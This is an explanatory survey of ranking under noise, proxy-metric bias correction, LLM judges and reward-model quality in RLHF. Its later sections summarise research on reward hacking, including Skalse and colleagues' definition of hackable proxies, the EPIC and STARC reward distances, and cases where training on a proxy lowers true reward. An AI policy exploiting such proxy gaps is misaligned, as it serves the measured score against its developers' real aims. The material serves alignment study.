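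*Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* recommends settling for a shortlist that contains some good designs, rather than trying to rank every design correctly. Its demonstration takes 200 designs with true values from 1 to 200, where 1 is the best, and adds random noise of up to 100 to each. Picking the 12 that look best catches about five of the true top 12 on average, and almost always catches at least one. Picking 12 at random catches fewer than one on average. The noise is half as large as the range of true values, which is too much to recover the full ranking accurately, but a useful shortlist is still easy to find.

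Another approach is to stop testing the obvious losers and use the remaining questions on the close contenders. The best way to divide a fixed number of samples depends on the true scores, so practical methods have to estimate it as they go. Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, prove that methods that follow this estimate often lose the exponential rate altogether. For right-or-wrong marks, this happens even with just two candidates. Roughly speaking, a run of bad luck can make a good candidate look as if it barely needs more testing, and the method then collects too little data to correct the mistake. Testing everyone equally keeps the exponential rate. So does reserving a fixed share of the samples for equal testing and dividing the rest adaptively, which can do better than equal testing alone if there are at least three candidates.

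A tester also usually can't know in advance how many samples are enough, because $\beta$ depends on the unknown true scores. Glynn and Juneja prove that, under mild conditions, a method that guarantees a given error rate for every problem where the measure has no upper limit would need infinitely many samples on average, even if the best candidate leads by a known margin. For example, if the measure is the money that an AI agent earns, an agent's high average might come from a huge payoff so rare that it never appears in the test.

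Benchmark scores are bounded, so they don't have this problem. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) found that 1 to 30 carefully chosen questions ranked 87 model-prompt combinations better than random samples of the same size. Its method picks questions on which models' results predict their results on many others. The paper warns that the method can fail for a new model that doesn't follow the same pattern.

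### When removing a bias makes the ranking worse

So far, the shared error has been the same for every candidate. If it is larger for some than for others, it doesn't cancel. Provenzano (2026) shows in *The Noise Is the Signal* that the obvious fix, estimating the error and subtracting it, can backfire.

The candidates here are themselves proxies. Online companies test changes by showing them to a random half of their customers. Because the outcome they care about, such as long-term profit, is slow and noisy, they look for a faster measure whose effects have tracked profit in past experiments. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, had 262 past experiments from one platform and 69 candidate proxies, of which 14 were individual metrics and 55 were combinations of them. The target outcome was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it.

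Researchers usually score a proxy by the *covariance* between its effects and the effects on profit, which is larger when the two tend to rise and fall together. But both effects are measured on the same customers, so if chance puts more big spenders in the group that sees a change, orders and profit will both look better even if the change did nothing. The observed covariance is therefore the true covariance plus a shared error, and researchers at several large companies have developed ways to remove it.

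Provenzano gives an example with two candidates.

| | True covariance | Shared error | Observed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A is truly better, and it also has the larger shared error because it is more closely related to profit among individual customers. Subtracting the error gives exactly the right values but shrinks A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2, while the noise from the limited number of experiments stays the same. If that noise gave the gap a standard error of 0.4, the chance of ranking B first would rise from about 2 percent to 31 percent. The corrected ranking would need 16 times as many experiments to be as reliable as the uncorrected one.

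Whether real proxies behave like A and B depends on whether the better ones have larger shared errors. To check, Provenzano split each experiment's customers in half and measured the proxy on one half and profit on the other, to get a measure of quality without any shared error. Across 69 candidate proxies, the Spearman correlation between this measure and the size of the shared error (itself expressed as a correlation) was 0.65. Most of the candidates are built from the same 14 metrics, so they provide weaker evidence than 69 independent proxies would. Among those 14 metrics alone, the correlation was 0.50, and its confidence interval included zero.

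Provenzano tested how the correction affects the ranking in a simulation that matched the archive, where the correct ranking was known. With 262 experiments, the uncorrected scores had a pairwise accuracy of 0.817. Removing part of the shared error lowered this to 0.788, and the most aggressive correction lowered it to 0.643. Another method had an accuracy of 0.421, mostly because it often produced no usable score. The simulation gave every method the exact size of the shared error, so bad estimates of it can't explain the loss. In a version with no shared error, the accuracy of the uncorrected ranking fell to 0.602, while that of the most aggressive correction hardly changed. Most of the uncorrected ranking's advantage therefore came from the shared error, which the corrections remove.

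One correction reduced the average bias in the scores from −0.187 to 0.006, but it added so much noise that the typical error (the root mean square) rose from 0.216 to 0.263. The ranking also got worse, with pairwise accuracy about ten points lower than with no correction and only 35 percent of the true top five found, against 67 percent. Noise is what makes a ranking worse, and a bias can even improve it if it favours the better candidates.

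A mild correction, which adjusts for noise in the proxy's own effects but not for the shared error, did improve the order, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.854. But when used to pick the top five, it had more than three times the regret of no correction.

The result reverses if the shared error favours the wrong candidates. If A's shared error were 0.2 and B's were 0.6, the observed values would be 1.2 and 1.4, and A would rank below B however many experiments were run, unless the error was corrected. This could easily happen with clicks if customers who click more also buy more, but clickbait raises clicks and lowers sales.

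Corrected scores also rank better than uncorrected ones when there is enough good data. With unlimited experiments, the most aggressive correction in the simulation would rank every pair correctly, while the uncorrected scores would stay at 0.909. The number of experiments a correction needs to beat the uncorrected scores depends on how well the company can measure profit. In this archive, only about 10 percent of the variation in measured profit effects was real. At that share, even 1,000 experiments weren't enough for any correction that fully removes the shared error. At 60 percent, one of the less aggressive corrections of this type would already be ahead with 262 experiments.

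Provenzano also tested the methods on held-out real experiments. The methods ranked in almost the same order as in the simulation, but no single method's difference from the uncorrected ranking was statistically significant. All the real data come from one company, and a few of the 262 experiments are so influential that the whole set carries about as much information as ten equally influential experiments would. Subtracting a helpful bias is a general risk, but how often companies run into it is an open question.

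### Correcting a model that marks other models

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers because human experts are slow and expensive. If the judge were equally lenient to every model, the ranking would stay the same. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's bias can favour weaker models and so change the ranking.

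Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Two better models get those 80 right and some of the others, for totals of 85 and 95. The first model shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it agrees with the judge on 95 questions and gets a mark of 95. The second shares only five and gets a mark of 85. The ranking is reversed because a model loses a mark for each of the judge's mistakes that it avoids. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, which answers 79 percent of MMLU correctly, mark ten of the leading models, and the models' order changed considerably.

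Human labels can remove this bias. The tester has the judge mark a large number of answers, has people mark a small number of the same kind, and uses the difference between the two on the small set to correct the judge's average. This makes the scores right on average, so the ranking will be right with enough human labels. Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels the judge saves. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones for a given model, the human labels are worth at most

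$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many answers the judge marks. They prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true marks no more often than the model gets its answers right (and at least half the time). So if the judged model is at least as good as the judge, the judge can at best double the value of the human labels.

For example, if a judge and a model are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, the judge would mark 180 out of 1,000 answers as wrong, but half of those would be correct. The formula gives a factor of about 1.6, so 1,000 human labels would be worth about 1,600.

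Simple right-or-wrong marks from a judge never helped as much as doubling the number of labels in experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. On MMLU the gain was often far smaller. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed this twofold limit for models at least as strong as the judge. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when a specialised judge is more reliable than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could help as much as having up to four times as many labels.

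Doubling the effective number of labels reduces the standard error of a score by about 30 percent. For a tester with 1,000 human labels, it would fall from 1.6 points to 1.1, which is useful but leaves the cost of human marking at the same order of magnitude. If the 51 and 49 percent models answered separate questions, going from 1,000 labels to the equivalent of 2,000 would lower the chance of ranking them wrongly from 19 percent to 10. In the earlier example, giving both models the same questions reduced that chance by more and didn't require a judge.

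Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine human and automatic marks to estimate the gap between two translation systems on the same texts. They prove that when automatic marks are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic *differences* in score. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40 percent of the labels. Dorner and colleagues' limit is about single scores and doesn't carry over directly to these differences. A judge that can only tell hard texts from easy ones would save labels when estimating one system's score but none when comparing two, because subtracting one system's score from the other's cancels out the difficulty of the texts.

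## Can a reward model rank every answer correctly and still mislead training?

Suppose a developer has solved all these estimation problems and has a reward model that puts every pair of answers in the right order. That would be enough for best-of-n but not for RLHF. RLHF adjusts a policy, and a policy's average score on such a reward model can rise while its average true reward falls. Even if the reward model also ranks policies correctly, its scores can be so close together that training hardly changes the policy.

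### Ranking answers and ranking policies

Take a prompt with three possible answers.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The proxy orders all three pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100 percent. Suppose policy P always gives the middle answer, while policy Q gives the worst or the best answer with equal probability. P's average true reward is 1 and Q's is 5, so Q is much better. But the proxy ranks P above Q, because P's average proxy reward is 9 and Q's is still 5.

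A policy gives each answer a probability, so its expected reward depends on the gaps between the answers' rewards as well as their order. Here the proxy scores the middle answer nearly as high as the best one, but its true reward is nearly as low as the worst one's.

Always giving the best answer is the top policy under both rewards, so a training run that reached the proxy's maximum would do no harm. But developers usually stop long before that, and they penalise the policy for moving far from where it started. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that does best under the usual RLHF objective is

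$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the starting policy gives the middle answer 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent, for an average true reward of 1.8. With $\lambda = 5$, training on the true reward would ideally raise this average to 4.6. Training on the proxy would raise it only to 2.2, because most of the probability stays on the middle answer.

A perfectly ordered proxy can waste most of the possible improvement, but this ideal policy is never worse than the starting one. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy's average true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between the true and proxy rewards, which can't be negative if the two always rise together.

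Actual training doesn't jump straight to the ideal policy, though, and on the way there the true average can fall. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simple policy that has one adjustable number for each answer, where a higher number makes the answer more likely. *Policy gradient*, the standard family of methods for RLHF, changes the number for answer $y$ at the rate

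$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gets a push upwards if it scores above average, and common answers get stronger pushes than rare ones.

For the starting policy above, the average proxy reward is 8.2. The middle answer scores 9 and gets a push of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The best answer scores 10, but because it is rare, its push is only 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18. The middle answer therefore gains probability, some of it taken from the best answer. If training follows these pushes in small steps without a penalty, the average true reward falls from 1.8 to about 1.67 before it starts to recover. Training on the true reward would lower the middle answer's probability from the start.

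### What it takes to rank every policy correctly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe from this problem. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. They call the proxy *hackable* if there are two policies with

$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi'),$$

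so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. This is a little weaker than asking for the same order, because an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is truly better.

They prove that this extra freedom is useless if every policy is allowed. An unhackable proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same average. A trivial proxy is safe only because it gives training no reason to prefer one policy over another.

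In the three-answer example, always giving the middle answer is as good under the true reward as a lottery with a 10 percent chance of the best answer and a 90 percent chance of the worst. Under the proxy, the lottery needs a 90 percent chance of the best answer to be as good. Any lottery with a chance between 10 and 90 percent is therefore better than the middle answer under the true reward but worse under the proxy. The proxy avoids all these mistakes only if it scores the middle answer one tenth of the way from worst to best, as the true reward does.

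The same argument applies to any other answer. Once the proxy has fixed the scores of the worst and best answers, the true rewards determine all the rest, so for a single prompt

$$\tilde r(y) = a\, r(y) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

Agreement on the order of all policies is therefore almost the same as score accuracy. The proxy can use a different zero point and unit, but it has to get the relative size of every gap between rewards right. Halving every reward preserves these relative sizes, but squaring every reward does not.

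The constant $b$ can differ from prompt to prompt, but the unit $a$ has to be the same for all of them. Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly but shrinks the gaps on coding prompts to a tenth of their true size. An update that loses 2 points on a coding prompt and gains 1 point on a poem will look like a gain of 0.8 when it is a loss of 1.

Considering only sensible policies doesn't help much. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, so policies with equal averages form flat, parallel surfaces. If the true reward's surfaces tilt differently from the proxy's, some small change to the policy will raise one average and lower the other. Any set of policies with room to move slightly in every direction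 allows such a change.

When the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. One example in the paper is a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms, which makes eight policies. If the true reward is 1 for each clean room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

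But the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose between actions at random. Cleaning the attic half the time is truly worth 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1, while the proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, which reverses their order. Language models already sample their outputs from a probability distribution, so the finite case offers little protection during training. It does apply to a developer who has finished training and only has to choose between five saved versions of a model.

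All this describes the worst case, because a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misjudges. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that later work should ignore very small losses and consider how likely training is to run into each mistake. Their theorem shows that a reward model with imperfect gaps always misorders some policies, but not how often those mistakes matter.

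### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A developer can't expect a learned reward to get every gap exactly right, so they need to measure how far off it is. Plain score error is a bad measure because it counts a harmless change of unit as error. It can also be small for two rewards that order the policies in opposite ways, if both rewards are tiny.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions. Researchers had usually tested a learned reward by training an agent on it and observing the agent's behavior, which can make a bad reward look good. If a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward orders them A, C, B, the agent will still choose A, and nobody will notice the mistake until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

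EPIC applies to tasks with many steps, such as moving a robot, where there is another kind of change that doesn't matter. Suppose the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ changes to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ gives each state a number and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The agent gets a bonus for entering a good state but pays it back when it leaves, so in the long run the total changes by an amount that depends only on where the agent started. This is *potential shaping*. EPIC first removes any shaping from both rewards, then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between them over a chosen set of moves, and reports

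$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping, a constant and a positive multiplier, and 1 if they are exact opposites. With a single prompt and no later steps, only the constant has to be removed, so the distance depends only on the Pearson correlation. For the three answers above, weighted equally, the Pearson correlation is 0.65 and the distance is 0.42, even though the Spearman correlation is 1.

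Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret. An agent that follows the learned reward perfectly loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

compared with one that follows the true reward perfectly. Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward, and $K$ is large if the agents often make moves that were rare in the set used for the comparison. The guarantee is loose. With a discount of 0.99, the number in front of $K$ is 1,600, so the distance has to be tiny before the bound rules out much.

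Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward rather than on how much policies can differ in the total they earn. A reward can contain large numbers even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same total, and the bound then permits a loss as large as the whole gap between them. Their own distances, called STARC metrics (from "standardised reward comparison"), also remove changes that redistribute an action's reward among the possible next states without altering its average. They then divide each reward by its size and measure the distance between the results.

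STARC distances are 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. If the proxy ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the true loss from switching to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max J - \min J\big)\, d,$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch which looks harmless really does cost a lot. In the three-answer example, the worst such switch is from a lottery with a 90 percent chance of the best answer to the certain middle answer. Both have a proxy average of 9, but the true average falls from 9 to 1, which is 80 percent of the whole range.

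In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the standard version of EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. But STARC needs some access to the environment, while EPIC was designed to work without it, in case the agent later has to act somewhere new. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

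Estimates of these distances can also be accurate enough to show which reward is closest to the true one, but too inaccurate to show whether it is close enough. Using a simulated robot arm, the STARC paper compared the true reward with four others. One was a shaped version of the true reward and should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 because the method adds up absolute values and so turns all noise into extra distance. The other three estimates were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71, in the expected order.

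Both distances also require the true reward or a good substitute, which people seldom have outside a benchmark. And both ignore scale, so a proxy that divides every reward by a thousand has a distance of 0. That proxy orders all policies correctly, but it may still be poor to train on.

### Why small gaps make training slow

In the policy-gradient formula, an answer's push depends on how far its reward is from the average. If all the answers that a policy is likely to give have almost the same reward, every push is tiny, whatever order the rewards are in. Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, which for a prompt $x$ and policy $\pi$ is

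$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

The variance of a reward model's scores under the policy is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from that policy. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, so it can be perfect even when the variance is close to zero.

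They prove that the time policy gradient needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$C \times \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty, the length of the answers and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. Low variance was already known to make the first step small. The harder part of the proof shows that the steps can't grow quickly, because the quantities that control their growth rate are small too.

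The second theorem compares two reward models for the simple policy with one adjustable number per answer. One ranks every answer correctly but gives them all rewards between 0 and $1/T$. The reward variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and training time grows at least in proportion to $T$, so a large enough $T$ makes training arbitrarily long. The other gives a reward of 1 to a single good answer $y$ and gives the rest rewards close to 0 in scrambled order. Its pairwise accuracy can be as low as 2 divided by the number of answers, or 0.2 percent for a thousand answers. Yet training with it takes time roughly proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, which is short if the starting policy already gives $y$ fairly often.

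The full theorem covers almost every combination of accuracies. At nearly any level of accuracy, some reward models work quickly and others hardly work at all, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad for training.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one language model may be poor for another. Suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a reward of 1 and every other answer −1. If a policy almost never produces the excellent answer, nearly everything it writes gets −1, and it has almost nothing to learn from. But a policy that produces that answer a tenth of the time would improve quickly.

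A proxy with perfect accuracy and high variance can still mislead training. In the three-answer example, the true reward and the proxy both have a variance of 7.56 under the starting policy, but the proxy pushes the policy towards the middle answer. The relative sizes of the gaps between the answers' scores determine which answer the policy moves towards, and variance helps determine how fast it moves.

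### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward because human judgements would have been expensive. They then trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labelled. The five training sets differed in what share of the pairs came from Pythia itself (*on-policy*) and what share came from an existing dataset of other models' answers (*off-policy*).

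They built a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This leaves every pair of answers to the same prompt in the right order. They then shifted and rescaled each reward so that all the rewards had the same mean and spread over the full set of prompts.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
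|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Trained on 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Trained on 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained on 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Trained on 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The shrunken reward raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even beat training on the true reward. The next table shows how well properties of the six reward models predicted the gain in true reward after one epoch.

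| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation with true gain | Spearman correlation with true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's answers | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy on other answers | −0.507 | −0.543 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.940 | 0.828 |

The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. There were only six reward models, and one was designed to have perfect accuracy and little variance, which pulls the correlations down. Razin and colleagues say that other sets of reward models can give different results.

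The strong result for variance is also the best of several. Four repeats of the experiment used the smaller Pythia-1B and changed the earlier training, the true reward or the method of rescaling. In these repeats, the Pearson correlation between variance and true gain ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. Combining variance with accuracy gave higher correlations, from 0.29 to 0.89.

The shrunken reward is an extreme case, since it nearly removes half the prompts from training. It also fails the test in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Its unit is a thousand times smaller on some prompts than on others, so it doesn't rank policies perfectly even though it ranks answers perfectly. Because the experiment combines wrong relative gaps with small gaps, it can't show how much each contributed. Changing the proportion of affected prompts or the amount of shrinking made little difference to the trends.

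The true reward's disadvantage also comes partly from the rescaling, which sets the variance over all answers to all prompts to 1. On that scale, a reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the true reward's spread is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and doesn't help in choosing an answer. In one of the repeats, Razin and colleagues instead divided each reward by its typical spread within a prompt, which should remove that disadvantage. The correlation between variance, still measured in the original way, and the true gain was then 0.28, down from 0.41.

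The advantage of the less accurate models was also temporary. Training lasted six epochs, and with longer training on an imperfect reward, the true score levelled off sooner and could fall. Training with the accurate rewards reached a given true score while changing the starting policy less, which helps a developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities.

A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The most effective reward model was RM-Tulu-V2-8B for one version of Llama-3.2-1B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with both versions, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers and never produced the largest true gain.

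### What changes if the rewards are normalised?

Multiplying the rewards by a constant widens small gaps between them, but when Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, the trends didn't change. Training estimates each update from a few sampled answers, and a larger multiplier increases the noise in that estimate along with the signal.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, rescales each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and replaces each reward $r_i$ by

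$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a reward model multiplies all its rewards for a prompt by 0.001, both the top and the bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor. As long as $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than the gaps, GRPO would therefore treat the shrunken reward in the Pythia experiment almost exactly like the true one. Razin and colleagues did run GRPO, and again found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy, but those runs used the four public reward models and not the shrunken one.

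*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with groups of two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The better answer always gets the same positive number and the worse one the same negative number, however large the gap. So a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy would produce exactly the same training as the true reward.

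This result favours ranking only because normalising discards the gaps in the true reward as well. An answer's average push now depends on how often it beats another answer from the same policy. In the three-answer example, the middle answer beats the other sampled answer 10 percent of the time and loses 10 percent of the time, so on average it gets no push. That would be equally true if it were worth 9 instead of 1, so normalising loses information that matters to a developer who cares about the average true reward.

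Normalisation preserves the relative gaps between rewards in larger groups, so the original problem returns. In a group with one answer of each kind, the normalised rewards are about −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4 under the true reward and −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8 under the proxy. The proxy therefore still pushes the middle answer up when the true reward would push it down.

Normalising scores within each prompt also changes how much each prompt counts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when answers are either right or wrong, GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability of being right, rather than the probability itself. In the idealised case with very large groups, a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 for a question the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for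 one it gets right 1 percent of the time. A policy can therefore improve on average under these weights without improving on the plain average.

Whether normalisation helps depends on why the gaps between scores were small. If the scores accurately reflect the answers' quality but on a tiny scale, dividing by their spread recovers the signal. If they are close because the reward model can barely distinguish the answers, the division mostly magnifies its errors. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors have one of 0.1. About 99 percent of the variance after normalisation is then error, yet the prompt influences training as much as one where the reward model is reliable.

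*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for reward models trained on comparisons. It found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded, but made little difference on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong marks. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about GRPO, that the minimum noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to that prompt's reward variance. Some developers avoid the problem by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that, according to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), subtracts the group's average without dividing by its spread.

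*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), however, proves that dividing by the spread speeds up training under fairly mild assumptions, because it allows bigger steps on prompts where they are safe. In its experiments on two sets of maths problems, the benefit was clearest in the middle of training. Noisy updates could hide it early on, and the gap stopped growing later. The problems had checkable answers, so the experiments don't show that the benefit would survive an unreliable reward model.

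### When the true reward is slow as well

Shang and colleagues, from the same group as Razin, show that perfectly matching the true reward can be the wrong aim for a proxy if training time is limited. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common at the start, training reinforces it more strongly, until the policy produces almost nothing else. The best answer becomes even rarer, so it takes a very long time to overtake the mediocre one.

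If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy never settles on that answer and moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at first, although the proof assumes exact updates and a simple policy. Other mistakes hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives, or for a bad answer that still scores below the policy's average.

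They turned this into a revised pairwise accuracy, which doesn't count a misordered pair as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the true gain stayed below 0.4.

The same problem can arise when developers give partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, to follow two checkable instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. An answer counted as correct only if it followed both. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other gave half a point for each instruction followed, so it never scored an incorrect answer above a correct one.

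When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, training with partial credit could teach it only that instruction, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. This is a more realistic version of the three-answer example. With partial credit, a policy that always follows only the easy instruction averages 0.5. A policy that follows both instructions 40 percent of the time and neither otherwise averages 0.4, but only the second policy ever gives a correct answer.

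GRPO's normalisation didn't prevent the problem in these runs. When the two instructions were about equally hard at first, both rewards tended to work well. In some other runs, the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward, presumably because correct answers were too rare at the start to give much signal.

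## Does pairwise accuracy predict how good the resulting policy is?

A reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is ideal for best-of-n but can still fail in RLHF. Real reward models order perhaps 60 to 90 percent of pairs correctly, and developers want to know whether the most accurate one will give them the best policy. The only sure way to find out is to try each one, which is too expensive to do routinely, but several research teams have done it for small collections of reward models. In their experiments, pairwise accuracy was a fairly good guide for best-of-n. For RLHF, it could rule out bad reward models but was little help in choosing among decent ones.

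### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had no true rewards to compare against, so they used reward models as both proxy and truth. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a reward model benchmark that gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

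They turned each reward model into a policy in two ways. One was best-of-n with 1,280 answers per prompt. The other was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient method for RLHF, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their outcome measure was

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is a policy's average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the proxy and the true reward with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 2, the true reward would raise that to 6 and the proxy raises it to 5, the measure is 3/4. Wen and colleagues use this number to stand for regret and name it the "normalised drop ratio", but it is really the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers. It rises as regret falls, so a positive correlation with accuracy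 means that accurate reward models lead to less regret.

| Correlation between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |

A Kendall's tau of 0.66 means the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for PPO. Picking the most accurate of all the proxies is less reliable. Wen and colleagues ranked the policy this proxy produced against the others and averaged the reciprocal of its rank. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, while picking one of nine proxies at random would give about 0.31.

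These figures are less precise than they look. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten reward models, so they carry much less information than 90 independent ones. The team later varied the penalty in PPO, and the runs with no penalty nominally repeated the experiment that gave a Spearman correlation of 0.61, but this time the correlation was 0.48. A moderate penalty raised it to 0.67, perhaps because the penalty makes training more stable and so more predictable. But with that penalty, the most accurate reward model was less likely to give the best policy, and its average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

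Random label flips are also a mild kind of error. They make a reward model's scores noisier in general, whereas a real reward model might consistently overrate long answers. In a smaller test, Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the amount of noise. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because these reward models were all similarly accurate.

### Which pairs make the best test?

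Some pairs predict the policy's quality better than others. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by their true reward and built separate tests from different parts of the list. The most predictive tests compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more than best-of-n does, so most of its answers end up near the top of the original list, where the reward model has to tell them apart.

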